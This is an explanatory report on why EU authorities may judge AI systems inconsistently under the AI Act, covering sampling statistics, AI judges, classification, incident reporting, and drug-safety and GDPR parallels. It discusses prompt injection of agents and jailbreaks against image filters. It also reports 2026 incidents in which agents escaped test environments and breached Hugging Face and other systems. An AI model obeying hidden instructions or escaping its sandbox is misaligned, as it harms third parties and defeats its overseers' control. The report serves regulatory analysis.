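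Testers who make too little effort also tend to make a model look safer than it is, because they miss dangerous capabilities or attack too gently to expose weak defences. In the agent exercise, agents sometimes treated a planted instruction as text to copy and never acted on it. Seah and colleagues took this as a sign that testers need more realistic attacks. So if Poland finds that 20% of hidden instructions work and Portugal finds 2%, and Poland's scoring holds up, then Poland's figure is a better estimate of what a determined applicant could do than Portugal's figure or an average of the two.

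### Scoring the answers

In the pilot, all three institutes tested Llama on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that each have one right answer. Singapore got 89.9% and the United States 96.4%, although they had used the same eight worked examples. The teams exchanged code and output logs and found two causes that nobody would have found from the final reports. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on the length of an answer. A right answer counts as wrong if the program fails to extract it or the length limit cuts it off. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, while the United Kingdom's was 94.8%.

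Safety tests don't have an answer key. In the agent exercise, two AI models judged the transcripts, and people then marked the same ones. One AI judge disagreed with the people in 15 to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23 to 41%. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal account, and the AI judges classified the request as harmless. In other tasks, an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question. People failed it for having started, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

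The AI judges were mostly more lenient than people, though both AI judges were stricter for Mandarin Chinese. This leniency can change a verdict. If a judge misses one failure in four, a model with a true failure rate of 6% is measured at 4.5% and passes a 5% limit.

Human annotators in the agent exercise also sometimes disagreed, for example on whether it is safe for an agent to unblock a website or to send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. In the languages exercise, some annotators changed their own verdicts when they read the same prompt again. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others often marked cases as impossible to assess.

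Two authorities can report different scores from identical markings if they treat tasks that nobody could assess differently. Seah and colleagues, who used 156 tasks in each language, defined the pass rate as passes divided by all tasks. If a model passed 70 of the 156, failed 70 and had 16 that nobody could assess, its pass rate would be 45%. An authority that left out the 16 would report 50%.

Authorities can also disagree about refusals. In the agent exercise, an agent that refused a harmless task failed, because a useless agent isn't safe. An authority concerned only with harm would pass it. This difference matters for the recruitment tool, because a version that rejects every CV with unusual formatting never obeys hidden text but also rejects those applicants without considering them.

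The institutes changed their methods as they went. After the pilot, they discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing how to report negative results. During the languages exercise, they added a label for cases that fit neither verdict. For the agent exercise, they used two AI judges instead of one and kept the judges' marks off the annotators' main sheet to avoid swaying them. France's institute also rewrote the judge's instructions, because the original version had the judge work out what type of task it was looking at, which the testers already knew. The exercise still ended with large disagreements, and Seah and colleagues recommend that testers agree on pass and fail criteria for ambiguous tasks before marking starts.

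### What 100 prompts can show

Suppose none of the differences described so far exist. Poland and Portugal test the same version of the tool, draw their prompts at random from the same large pool, put in equal effort and score every response correctly. The tool's true failure rate is 6% and the limit is 5%, so the tool should fail. Each authority runs 100 prompts and rejects the tool if it fails more than five.

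Assume that the prompts are independent trials, meaning that the result of one tells nothing about the result of the next. The chance of exactly k failures is then

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.06^k × 0.94^(100 − k)

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k prompts out of 100. For zero to five failures this gives 0.2%, 1.3%, 4.1%, 8.6%, 13.4% and 16.4%, which add up to 44%. So each authority has a 44% chance of wrongly passing the tool and a 56% chance of failing it. They contradict each other if Poland fails it and Portugal passes it, or the reverse:

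0.56 × 0.44 + 0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.49

Two authorities using identical methods would disagree about half the time, as often as if each had tossed a coin. If all 27 countries ran the test, about 15 would fail the tool and 12 would pass it.

Authorities disagree less often when they test with more prompts. If each uses 1,000 prompts and the limit is 50 failures, each authority fails the tool about 90% of the time, so two authorities disagree about 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). Disagreement falls even more when the tool's true failure rate is further from the limit.

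| True failure rate | One authority fails the tool, 100 prompts | Two authorities disagree, 100 prompts | Two authorities disagree, 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 6% | 56% | 49% | 18% |
| 10% | 94% | 11% | under 0.1% |

Chance is therefore mainly a problem for borderline systems. These may be common, because a provider who knows the limit has an incentive to stop improving a tool once it is just below that limit.

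The prompts may not be independent, because testers often write one attack and reword it several times. Suppose the 1,000 prompts are 200 attacks in five wordings each, and all five wordings of an attack succeed or fail together. The sample then contains only 200 independent trials, and the chance that the two authorities disagree goes back up from 18% to about 45%. If an authority reports only "1,000 prompts", readers cannot see this, and the authority may not know it either.

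The joint exercises had the same limits. Each result in the agent exercise comes from a single run of 156 tasks, and Seah and colleagues point out that a 2% difference is about three tasks. The better of the two agents passed 46% of tasks on average across languages. On 156 tasks, a figure like that has a margin of error of roughly eight points either way, which would be larger than many of the differences between languages.

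Authorities could avoid many contradictions by allowing an inconclusive result as well as pass and fail. If a tool fails 6 of 100 prompts, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. With a 5% limit, this means the tool is close to the limit or above it, and the inspector should run more prompts before deciding.

### Where the limit sits

More testing cannot reconcile authorities that apply different limits. Suppose Poland fails the tool if the rate is above 5%, Portugal fails it if the rate is above 8%, and the true rate is still 6%. They disagree about 54% of the time with 100 prompts each and about 90% of the time with 1,000 each, because the larger samples let each authority measure accurately enough to apply its own limit correctly. If two authorities disagree more often as their samples grow, different limits are probably the reason.

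The Act sets no numerical threshold for bias, robustness, accuracy or explainability, and *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2026) reports no consensus on what threshold would count as compliance. Buscemi and colleagues are engineers and lawyers, one of them at the AI Office, and they describe a gap between their two professions. An engineer asked to assess robustness looks for a benchmark and a threshold, while a lawyer thinks about duties and the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work. Unless authorities share what they learn, each will depend on the judgment of its own experts.

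Harmonised standards are supposed to fill the gap. European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request, and a provider who follows them is presumed to comply with the matching duties. If a standard fixed the prompts, the sample size and the limit, Poland and Portugal would have much less to disagree about. However, the standards for the Act are late. Under the recitals of the Omnibus (the explanatory text before the articles), the Commission should also request further standards that combine the AI rules with the rules for products such as medical devices.

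Providers may ignore standards and show compliance another way, which the authority must then judge for itself. A threshold set too early might also be wrong, and then all 27 authorities would make the same mistake. Buscemi and colleagues leave thresholds out of their framework partly for this reason. Standardising methods first would be a sensible compromise. If every authority drew its sample and scored answers in the same way, they could still disagree about whether 6% is acceptable, but they would have measured it the same way.

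### The ban on intimate images

Authorities that agree on a test result still have to decide whether it fits the words of the law. The Act's newest prohibition, for example, covers AI that produces intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material. An app designed to undress people in photographs should cause little dispute, but an ordinary image generator that sometimes does this is harder to judge. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the ban to such a generator if the output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

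If a small company sold a photo editor in Poland and Portugal, the authorities would find some questions already answered. The ban covers realistic depictions of identifiable people with exposed intimate parts or in sexually explicit activity. It excludes cartoons, pictures in which intimate parts stay covered, and edits to an existing intimate image that only change the background or brightness. Inspectors would still disagree about some pictures, but most would be easy to judge.

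"Reproducible" is harder to interpret, because it can mean either that anyone with enough patience can get the image or that the same request reliably gives the same result. If a certain request gets past the editor's filters one time in fifty, an inspector who tries it ten times has an 18% chance of seeing a forbidden image, and one who tries it 200 times has a 98% chance. The image is reproducible in the first sense but not in the second.

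Whether safeguards are "adequate" depends on the same choice. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. They must also withstand foreseeable ways of getting round them that need no significant technical modification. Rewording a request or translating it into Polish surely counts. Retraining a downloaded model to remove its refusals probably doesn't. A two-page jailbreak that anyone can copy from a forum is somewhere in between, and two reasonable inspectors could classify it differently.

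Poland and Portugal would first have to agree on what kind of user to assume, including how skilled the user is, which tricks they know and how many attempts they will make. Both authorities could then measure reproducibility as a rate, and judge adequacy by how far the safeguards lower that rate and how they compare with those of rival products. Otherwise, Poland could simulate a persistent abuser and Portugal a casual user, and they could reach opposite verdicts even if both applied the same legal terms faithfully.

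Producing child sexual abuse material is a crime, which also complicates testing for it. The recitals permit evaluators to generate it when they check compliance, but tie this permission to defences in national law. An authority in a country with a narrow defence may therefore be unable to run a test that an authority in another country runs routinely.

In early January 2026, people on the social network X were using its image generator, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. By then X had announced limits on editing pictures of real people, so the Commission began with a somewhat different product from the one Indonesia had blocked. The comparison is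 loose because these bodies were applying different laws. Still, as with ChatGPT in 2023, officials mainly disagreed about whether to stop the service before investigating it.

Under the new ban, the AI Office alone would judge Grok on X, because X is a very large online platform. Contradictory verdicts are more likely for the many small apps that do the same thing, because national authorities supervise them.

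### Whether a system is high-risk

Most systems are tested only if they are first classified as high-risk. Article 6 bases this classification on what the provider intends the system to do, so two authorities can agree on everything a system does and still disagree about its category.

The recruitment tool's provider can claim the exemption for systems without significant risk if, for example, the tool performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. A system that profiles people, meaning that it uses their data to evaluate them, cannot be exempt. A tool that converts CVs into a common format is probably exempt, but one that ranks applicants is not. The provider will describe something in between, such as a tool that writes a three-line summary of each applicant and highlights "relevant experience". Poland's authority might treat that as preparation for a human assessment,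 while Portugal's might treat it as profiling.

National authorities will also have less information at first, because the Omnibus reduced what providers of exempt systems must enter in the EU database. The provider's reasons for claiming the exemption are in its written assessment, which some authorities will request more often than others.

Authorities can also disagree over what counts as a "safety component" when AI is built into a regulated product. The Omnibus narrowed the term because lawmakers thought the old definition covered too much. A component now qualifies only if its intended purpose, as the provider determines it, is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or performance don't count. If an AI system predicts when the parts of a lift will wear out, its maker can say it is meant to save on repairs, even if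 an inspector thinks it keeps lifts from failing with people inside. The new definition favours the maker's account, which may lead authorities to agree more often but lets companies choose their category.

AI agents fit this scheme badly because the same agent can book travel and screen job applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, and conclude that agents are not necessarily high-risk. Buscemi and colleagues list related open questions, including what counts as an AI system, who counts as its provider and how big a change legally makes it a new system.

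The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines with practical examples of high-risk and other uses. Examples help with the cases they resemble, so disputes will mostly concern the rest, which may be numerous. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI classified 106 AI systems under a draft of the Act. It judged 18% high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide about the other 40%. Lawmakers have since rewritten the rules, so the undecided share could be quite different now. The study also measured how often one team was unsure, not how often two teams would disagree. The authorities could measure disagreement by each classifying the same 100 written descriptions of AI systems and calculating κ for every pair. They wouldn't need access to any system, so they could do this well before December 2027.

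## Judging AI incidents: what counts, what caused it, and what to do

Inspectors can choose when to classify or test a system, but they learn of an incident after the harm, usually with incomplete facts and a short deadline. The authority must decide whether the provider had to report the event, whether the AI system caused it, and what to do about the system.

Authorities can agree on one of these questions and disagree on the next. Suppose the recruitment tool ranks women below equally qualified men in both Poland and Portugal. Both authorities might agree that the provider had to report this, but only Poland's might conclude that the tool, rather than the employers who relied on it, kept women out of interviews. Or both might blame the tool, but Poland might withdraw it while Portugal gives the provider two months to fix it.

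### When a provider has to report

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report any "serious incident". The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
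- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider reports to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. If it doesn't know where that was, it reports to the authority of the country where the deployer has its business. It must report immediately, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach that harms people in several member states. An incomplete first report is enough to meet the deadline. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must tell the Commission about the incident even if it takes none.

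No system legally counts as high-risk before December 2027, so Article 73 probably has no practical effect until then.

Authorities have the most room to disagree over what makes an incident "serious". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), released for comment that September, narrows the term in several ways. A disruption of infrastructure counts only if it is irreversible, for example if a substation has to be rebuilt or patient records are permanently lost. A three-day power cut that leaves the grid undamaged would not be reportable on that ground. A breach of fundamental rights counts only if it interferes significantly with those rights "on a large scale".

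The guidance gives no number for "large scale". One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender, but it is unclear how to count those candidates. If the tool wrongly rejected 40 women in Portugal and 4,000 across the EU, Portugal's authority could count only its own 40 and treat the problem as local, while Poland's could use the EU total. Counting across the EU makes more sense because the same software made all the mistakes, but an authority needs the other countries' figures to do it.

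Under Article 73, manufacturers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the device in the running example suggests a wrong diagnosis and a patient is harmed, the manufacturer instead reports the incident under medical device law, possibly to an authority that has never handled an AI case.

### Did the system cause the harm?

The draft guidance uses a counterfactual test, under which an incident caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Where that is uncertain, it is enough that avoiding the harm would have been "reasonably likely", or "more probable" than not, without the incident. These are two different standards, so applying them to the same incident can lead to opposite conclusions.

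Take a tool that ranks emergency calls by urgency, another use on the Act's high-risk list. Suppose that staff without the tool misjudge 10 of every 100 heart attack calls, and that staff with the tool misjudge 18. The tool then accounts for 8 of the 18 errors:

share due to the tool = (errors with the tool − errors without it) / errors with the tool = (18 − 10) / 18 ≈ 44%

If a caller dies after such an error, the tool probably did not cause that particular death, because it accounts for only 44% of the errors (8 of the 18 per 100 calls). An authority that asks whether the tool was "more probably than not" the cause would say no to all 18, and so would never record any of the eight extra errors the tool causes. One that asks whether avoiding the error was "reasonably likely" could say yes to all 18. A tool's share of the errors passes 50% only when it more than doubles the error rate.

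Any single case file also lacks the comparison figure of 10 errors without the tool. An inspector who has only the file must guess it, and experts guess differently even in drug safety, a field with decades of practice. In *Agreement of expert judgment in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions* (Arimone, Bégaud and colleagues, 2005), five specialists rated how likely it was that a drug had caused each of 150 suspected side effects. Their agreement, measured by κ, was only about 0.20.

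Under Article 73, the provider judges causation first, because its duty to report depends on a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that sincerely believes its customers were at fault may never send a report, leaving the authority with none to assess.

### Who receives reports about the same model

In the running example, several products use the same model. If the model's tendency to obey hidden instructions harms people, the reports go to different places.

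| Incident | Who reports | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm's recruitment tool shuts out applicants on a large scale | The firm that sells the tool | The national authority where it happened |
| The same failure in a recruitment tool that the model's maker sells | The model's maker | The AI Office, which passes it to the authority in the provider's home country |
| The medical device harms a patient | The manufacturer | The medical device authority, under device law |
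| The model itself is involved in a serious incident | The company that trained the model | The AI Office and, "as appropriate", national authorities |

The Digital Omnibus added the second row. This should make verdicts on such tools more consistent, because one office will see every report. But the authority in the country where applicants lost out may not receive the report.

The last row applies only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 55 requires their providers to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary code of practice allows five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked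 German wiki*.

The code also covers events that stop short of harm. Hennis (2026), in the training firm commentary *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that signatories must consider "near misses" when they reassess their safety measures, although the Act never mentions near misses. Signatories must track them but don't have to report them.

### How drug safety shares its evidence

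Medicines regulators have dealt with the same three questions for decades, and they ask much less of the person who reports. A doctor or patient can report a suspected side effect without showing that the medicine caused it. Reports from across the EU go into EudraVigilance, a database the European Medicines Agency (EMA) has run since 2001. Companies and national agencies must enter serious suspected reactions within 15 days and the rest within 90. Everyone codes reactions with the same dictionary of medical terms, so a stroke in Finland is recorded under the same term as one in Greece.

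EMA and the national agencies then search the database for signals, meaning hints of a new or changed risk that deserve a closer look. Much of this work rests on a simple comparison called the reporting odds ratio. Suppose that 12 of the 1,000 reports on a medicine mention liver injury, against 400 of the 100,000 reports on all other medicines:

ROR = (12 / 988) / (400 / 99,600) ≈ 3.0

Liver injury is about three times as prominent in this medicine's reports as in the others. With only 12 cases, the true figure is uncertain, so analysts compute a 95% confidence interval, here about 1.7 to 5.4. The lower end is above 1, which is normally enough to flag the medicine and liver injury as a pair if there are at least a few reports.

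A flag doesn't prove that the medicine causes liver injury. Doctors may have reported the injury more often after reading about it in the news, or the medicine may go mainly to people whose livers were already damaged. The ratio also can't show how common the injury is, because the database doesn't count people who took the medicine and stayed well. Specialists therefore read the individual cases before they confirm a signal and pass it on.

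Confirmed signals go to EMA's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC). Each member state appoints a member, and the committee also includes independent experts and representatives of patients and health professionals.

One recent signal concerned semaglutide, the ingredient in the diabetes and weight-loss medicines Ozempic and Wegovy. In 2024, studies began to link it to a rare condition that damages the optic nerve and can cause sudden loss of sight. That December, Denmark's medicines agency asked the PRAC to assess two new Danish studies. The committee opened a review in January 2025 of laboratory work, clinical trials, reports from patients and published research.

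In June 2025 it concluded that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk in adults with type 2 diabetes, which means about one extra case for every 10,000 people who take the drug for a year. It recommended adding the condition to the product information as a very rare side effect, and advised patients with a confirmed diagnosis to stop treatment. Patients in every country got the same warning, although Denmark had the evidence first.

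If a national agency wants to go further than a warning, the matter can become a safety referral, in which the PRAC reviews the medicine for the whole EU. In an urgent case, an agency may suspend a medicine on its own territory, but doing so triggers an EU review. France announced in January 2013 that it would suspend Diane-35, an acne treatment that many women also took as a contraceptive, after linking four deaths over 25 years to blood clots. The PRAC found that the benefits still outweighed the risks for a narrower group of patients. A majority of national agencies backed this finding, and the Commission made it binding that July. Diane-35 was back on sale in France in January 2014.

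France and the other countries had known about the same risk, since doctors already knew that such hormones can cause clots. They disagreed over whether it justified a suspension, and the referral settled that for them. (Disputes over licensing a medicine in the first place follow a similar path.)

### The AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021

The EU licensed the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine for all adults on 29 January 2021. In March several countries received reports of unusual blood clots with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. Denmark suspended the vaccine on 11 March. Germany, France, Italy and Spain did so on 15 March, three days before the PRAC was due to report.

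On 18 March the committee found that the vaccine did not raise the overall risk of clots but might be linked to these rare ones. On 7 April it recommended listing them as a very rare side effect. By then it had reviewed 86 cases in detail, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people who had received the vaccine in Europe. It did not find age or sex to be a proven risk factor, partly because many countries had given the vaccine mostly to women under 60, such as nurses and teachers.

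Every country now had the same causal finding, but they responded differently. Finland and Sweden gave the vaccine only to people aged 65 and over, Germany generally to those over 60, France to those over 55 and Greece to those over 30. Health ministers met on the day of the PRAC's finding and could not agree on a common age. On 14 April Denmark dropped the vaccine from its programme altogether.

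EMA published an analysis on 23 April that explains much of this spread. For every 100,000 people who received a first dose, EMA estimated how many clots the vaccine would cause and how many hospital stays it would prevent over four months.

| Age | Clots with low platelets | Hospital stays prevented, low infection | Hospital stays prevented, high infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 1.9 | 4 | 64 |
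| 80 and over | 0.4 | 151 | 1,239 |

"Low" meant 55 new infections a month per 100,000 people and "high" meant 886. The vaccine was clearly worth having everywhere for people over 80, but for people in their twenties that depended on the infection rate.

The decision also depended on which other vaccines a country had. The analysis compares the vaccine with no vaccine, but a country with enough of the Pfizer or Moderna vaccines was choosing between AstraZeneca now and another vaccine a few weeks later. If the wait is one month and the benefit builds up evenly over the four months, AstraZeneca prevents only about one hospital stay per 100,000 young adults when infection rates are low, against 1.9 clots. When infection rates are high, it prevents 16. This calculation is crude, but it shows that two sensible governments could use the same table and reach opposite decisions.

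Denmark's situation was close to the first of these. It had the epidemic under control, had already vaccinated most elderly people and could get other vaccines. Its health authority expected that dropping the vaccine would delay the end of the programme from late July to early August. The authority's director, Søren Brostrøm, said he would have kept the vaccine if Denmark had been in the middle of a severe outbreak. The Danish decision was therefore a justified divergence by the test of swapping files, because Denmark would have decided differently if it had faced another country's infection rate and supplies.

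It was also lawful. The EU licence allowed the vaccine on the market and stayed valid in Denmark, but each country decides how to run its own vaccination campaign. A close parallel in AI would be a public employment service that stops using a tool every market surveillance authority considers compliant. That would be a customer's decision, and a comparison of authorities should leave it out.

Other parts of the episode are harder to defend. On 15 March Germany, France and Italy all suspended the vaccine without waiting for the PRAC's assessment. Germany at least acted on new evidence. Its vaccine regulator, the Paul Ehrlich Institute, had just received further reports of the rare clots in veins of the brain and advised a suspension. It knew of seven such cases among about 1.6 million vaccinated people. Nicola Magrini, the head of Italy's medicines agency, called the Italian suspension a political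 choice that followed the German and French ones. Infection rates and vaccine supplies could justify some differences in age limits, but probably not a ten-year gap between France and its northern neighbours, much of which presumably came from caution. So there was some real inconsistency, though less than there appears to be when the national decisions are simply listed.

### Countries that report more seem to have more harm

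The shared evidence was less uniform than it looked, because the rates of clotting differed more than tenfold. *Thrombosis and Thrombocytopenia after ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 Vaccination* (Schultz, Sørvoll and colleagues, 2021) described five patients among about 133,000 people in Norway who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, or one in 27,000. The PRAC's 86 cases in 25 million come to one in 290,000. Denmark used a figure of about one in 40,000.

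Part of this tenfold gap is real, because Norway had mostly vaccinated health workers under 65, and part is chance, because there were only five cases. But Norwegian doctors were also looking for the condition, while the European total counted only cases that somebody recognised and reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. A country with few reports may therefore have a safe product, or its doctors may not be reporting the side effects.

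Decisions to withdraw medicines also vary, at least worldwide. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that 43 of the 462 medicines had been withdrawn everywhere and 179 in only one country. Some were probably never sold in many countries, so these figures overstate the disagreement. Within the EU, Zeitoun and colleagues found the same unevenness in warning letters, as described earlier.

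AI authorities should expect larger gaps than these at first. Patients and doctors can report side effects directly, but Article 73 relies on providers, who may not learn of an applicant's rejection or may explain it away. Authorities also have no common dictionary of AI failures, so one may file "obeyed hidden text" under security and another under accuracy. Nor can they compute an incident rate without knowing how many CVs the tool has read, so the country that looks hardest for incidents will appear to have the most dangerous software. Providers could easily supply the number of CVs, and authorities should ask for it in every report.

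### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. These are the first serious AI incidents that European authorities have had to judge under the Act, although they fall under the rules on general-purpose models rather than Article 73.

The European authorities learned of the incidents in several ways. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, announced an intrusion on 16 July and told law enforcement, but did not know who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. It also notified the AI Office. Anthropic announced that its model had reached three organisations.

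In another case, outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had spent two months in the spring posting about 18,000 messages on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, and two days later a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report. He would not say when it arrived, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether it met the duty to report "without undue delay".

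Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, dated 18 September, contradicts this, stating that OpenAI did not report the wiki incident. Regnier's on-the-record statement is the better evidence. In the same article, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, in May, involving the software registry RubyGems. OpenAI maintained that its agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the researchers' more serious allegations.

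Within a few months, one company reported one event promptly, reported another at an unknown time and did not report a third. The three events differ in gravity, and the law is vague about the threshold. Hennis doubts that the wiki met the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and nobody has shown serious damage to property. If that is right, OpenAI reported something it didn't have to, and a company that read the definition strictly would not have reported it to the AI Office.

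Even the clearest case, the Hugging Face intrusion, raises the legal question of whether the EU AI Act's duties apply. The intrusion mainly involved an internal research model that OpenAI had never released, while the Act's duties on models begin when a company places a model on the market, and the Act exempts research. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the events could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The answer determines whether the AI Office has an incident to judge, whatever happened to the victims.

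Causation was hardly disputed in the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI accepted that its models were responsible. But OpenAI changed its view of what kind of failure it was. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first treated the intrusion as a security issue and later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The distinction affects the remedy, because a security failure calls for a stronger test environment, while a misaligned model may also need different training. A regulator who settled for the first explanation could have closed the case too early.

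The Commission's questions have become more specific. On 1 September it announced that it had sent requests for information to dozens of companies (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the AI Office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic provided voluntarily insufficient and had sent both companies formal requests. The Commission's requests to model providers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on incidents in which companies had lost control of models.

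In November the Commission went back to both companies to ask how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December it was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations were reportedly close.

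The AI Office is the only authority that judges these incidents under the Act, so 27 national judgments on the same model are unlikely. But four months after the first disclosure, it was still asking the companies how many incidents there were and which countries they affected, which a medicines regulator would look up. The nearest equivalent for AI models would be a shared register that national authorities can search, covering near misses as well as incidents, with reports from developers, victims and outside researchers. Germany's authorities could then have found the wiki case and any similar ones before deciding whether it needed action in Germany.

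## Forum shopping: when a company can choose its regulator

When authorities reach different verdicts, companies have a reason to care which one decides. Suppose one certifier tests the medical device by attacking it with instructions hidden in patient files, while another only reads the manufacturer's own test report. A manufacturer that picks the second because it expects an easier pass is forum shopping.

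Forum shopping pays only under four conditions:

- The company can choose who decides. Competition authorities, by contrast, divide cases among themselves, so a company under investigation has no say.
- The verdict counts in other countries.
- The authorities differ predictably, so the company knows where to go.
- The gain is larger than the cost of moving or applying elsewhere.

A company that opens its European headquarters in Dublin for the tax rate, the language or the supply of engineers is making an ordinary choice of location, even if the Irish regulator turns out to be lenient. The company is forum shopping if it would not have chosen Dublin had the Irish and German regulators swapped staff.

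Complainants also choose authorities, usually because they are strict. The GDPR lets people complain where they live, where they work or where the breach happened. In May 2018, when the regulation began to apply, privacy groups took complaints about Google to the French regulator, although Google's European headquarters were in Dublin. France fined Google €50 million the following January, after finding that the Dublin office did not make the decisions at issue. This is a milder problem than a company choosing a lenient authority, because a company can appeal against a strict decision, as Google could, while patients rarely get the chance to appeal against a lenient one.

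### Choosing who assesses a medicine

A company that wants to sell a medicine in several EU countries can choose which national agency leads the assessment. The other countries must accept the result unless they see a "potential serious risk to public health" (Ebbers, Langedijk and colleagues, 2015, *An analysis of marketing authorisation applications*).

The EU has removed this choice for some products. Biological medicines and new substances for cancer, HIV, diabetes and several other diseases must go to the European Medicines Agency for a single licence. The choice remains mostly for generics (copies of existing medicines), which accounted for 78% of the 10,392 procedures from 2006 to 2013 that Ebbers and colleagues counted.

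National agencies compete for this work. In its flyer *Why to choose AT as RMS* (2021), Austria's medicines agency, BASG, promises companies to keep procedures as short as possible and says that more than half regularly finish early. (RMS, or reference member state, is the official term for the lead country.) In *RMS News* (2026), BASG reports that it ranked tenth among lead countries for finished procedures in 2025 and thanks companies for their trust. Portugal's agency, Infarmed (2026), lists its own fourth place among the year's highlights.

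The agencies also earn fees from the companies they assess. Abraham (2002) argued in *Making regulation responsive to commercial interests* that the agencies had come to depend heavily on these fees and were competing for them.

Research on whether this competition harms patients is thin and old. In the late 1990s, *Harmonising and competing for medicines regulation*, by Abraham and Lewis, drew on 42 interviews with regulators and industry staff in Brussels, Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Most of the industry staff expected no harm to public health. At least half of the regulators worried that harmonised safety standards and the race to approve drugs quickly threatened it, and the Swedish regulators worried most. Abraham and Lewis could not check either view because the procedures were secret. The interviews are good evidence that regulators felt pressure to be fast,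 but they don't show whether any agency approved a medicine that a slower one would have refused.

Figures on where companies apply are less alarming. Denmark led 71 of the 1,310 procedures that began in 2024 for medicines without an existing EU licence, according to the Danish Medicines Agency (2025). That is 5.4%, compared with 3.7% if the 27 member states had shared the work equally. Denmark's share rose from 3.5% in the second quarter to 8.9% in the third, and Danish standards are very unlikely to have changed that much in three months. The same agency led only one of 74 procedures for veterinary medicines. Companies may choose countries that have the right specialists, which would also explain why Austria leads in herbal medicines.

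Lead countries may differ in how strict they are. Among the few applications that other countries disputed, more than half of those led by Denmark failed, compared with 5% for the Netherlands and none of Sweden's 37. Denmark may have been too lenient with weak applications, or it may have received more of them by chance. If it was too lenient, those companies didn't benefit, because other countries stopped their applications.

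Choosing a lead country takes little effort, but companies can't always get the one they want. Belgium's agency asks them to reserve a slot at least three months ahead, according to FAMHP's *Strategy paper for Reference Member State request* (2025). Austria accepts only as much work as its assessors can handle, according to BASG's *DCP/MRP/RUP/SRP Slots*, so a company may end up with Austria because it has a free slot. Both the old and new lead countries must agree to any later change, according to BASG's *RMS transfer*.

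Medicine companies can choose their regulator, its decision carries over to other countries, and switching regulators is easy. Nobody has shown that some agencies are predictably lenient, partly because of the secrecy that Abraham and Lewis encountered.

### Ireland and the technology companies

A company has less freedom to choose its regulator under the GDPR. In cross-border cases it deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of its main establishment. That authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board settles the dispute and the lead authority must follow its decision.

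The company can't simply nominate a country. In February 2024 the Board concluded that a European headquarters counts as the main establishment only if it decides how the company uses personal data and has the power to put those decisions into practice.

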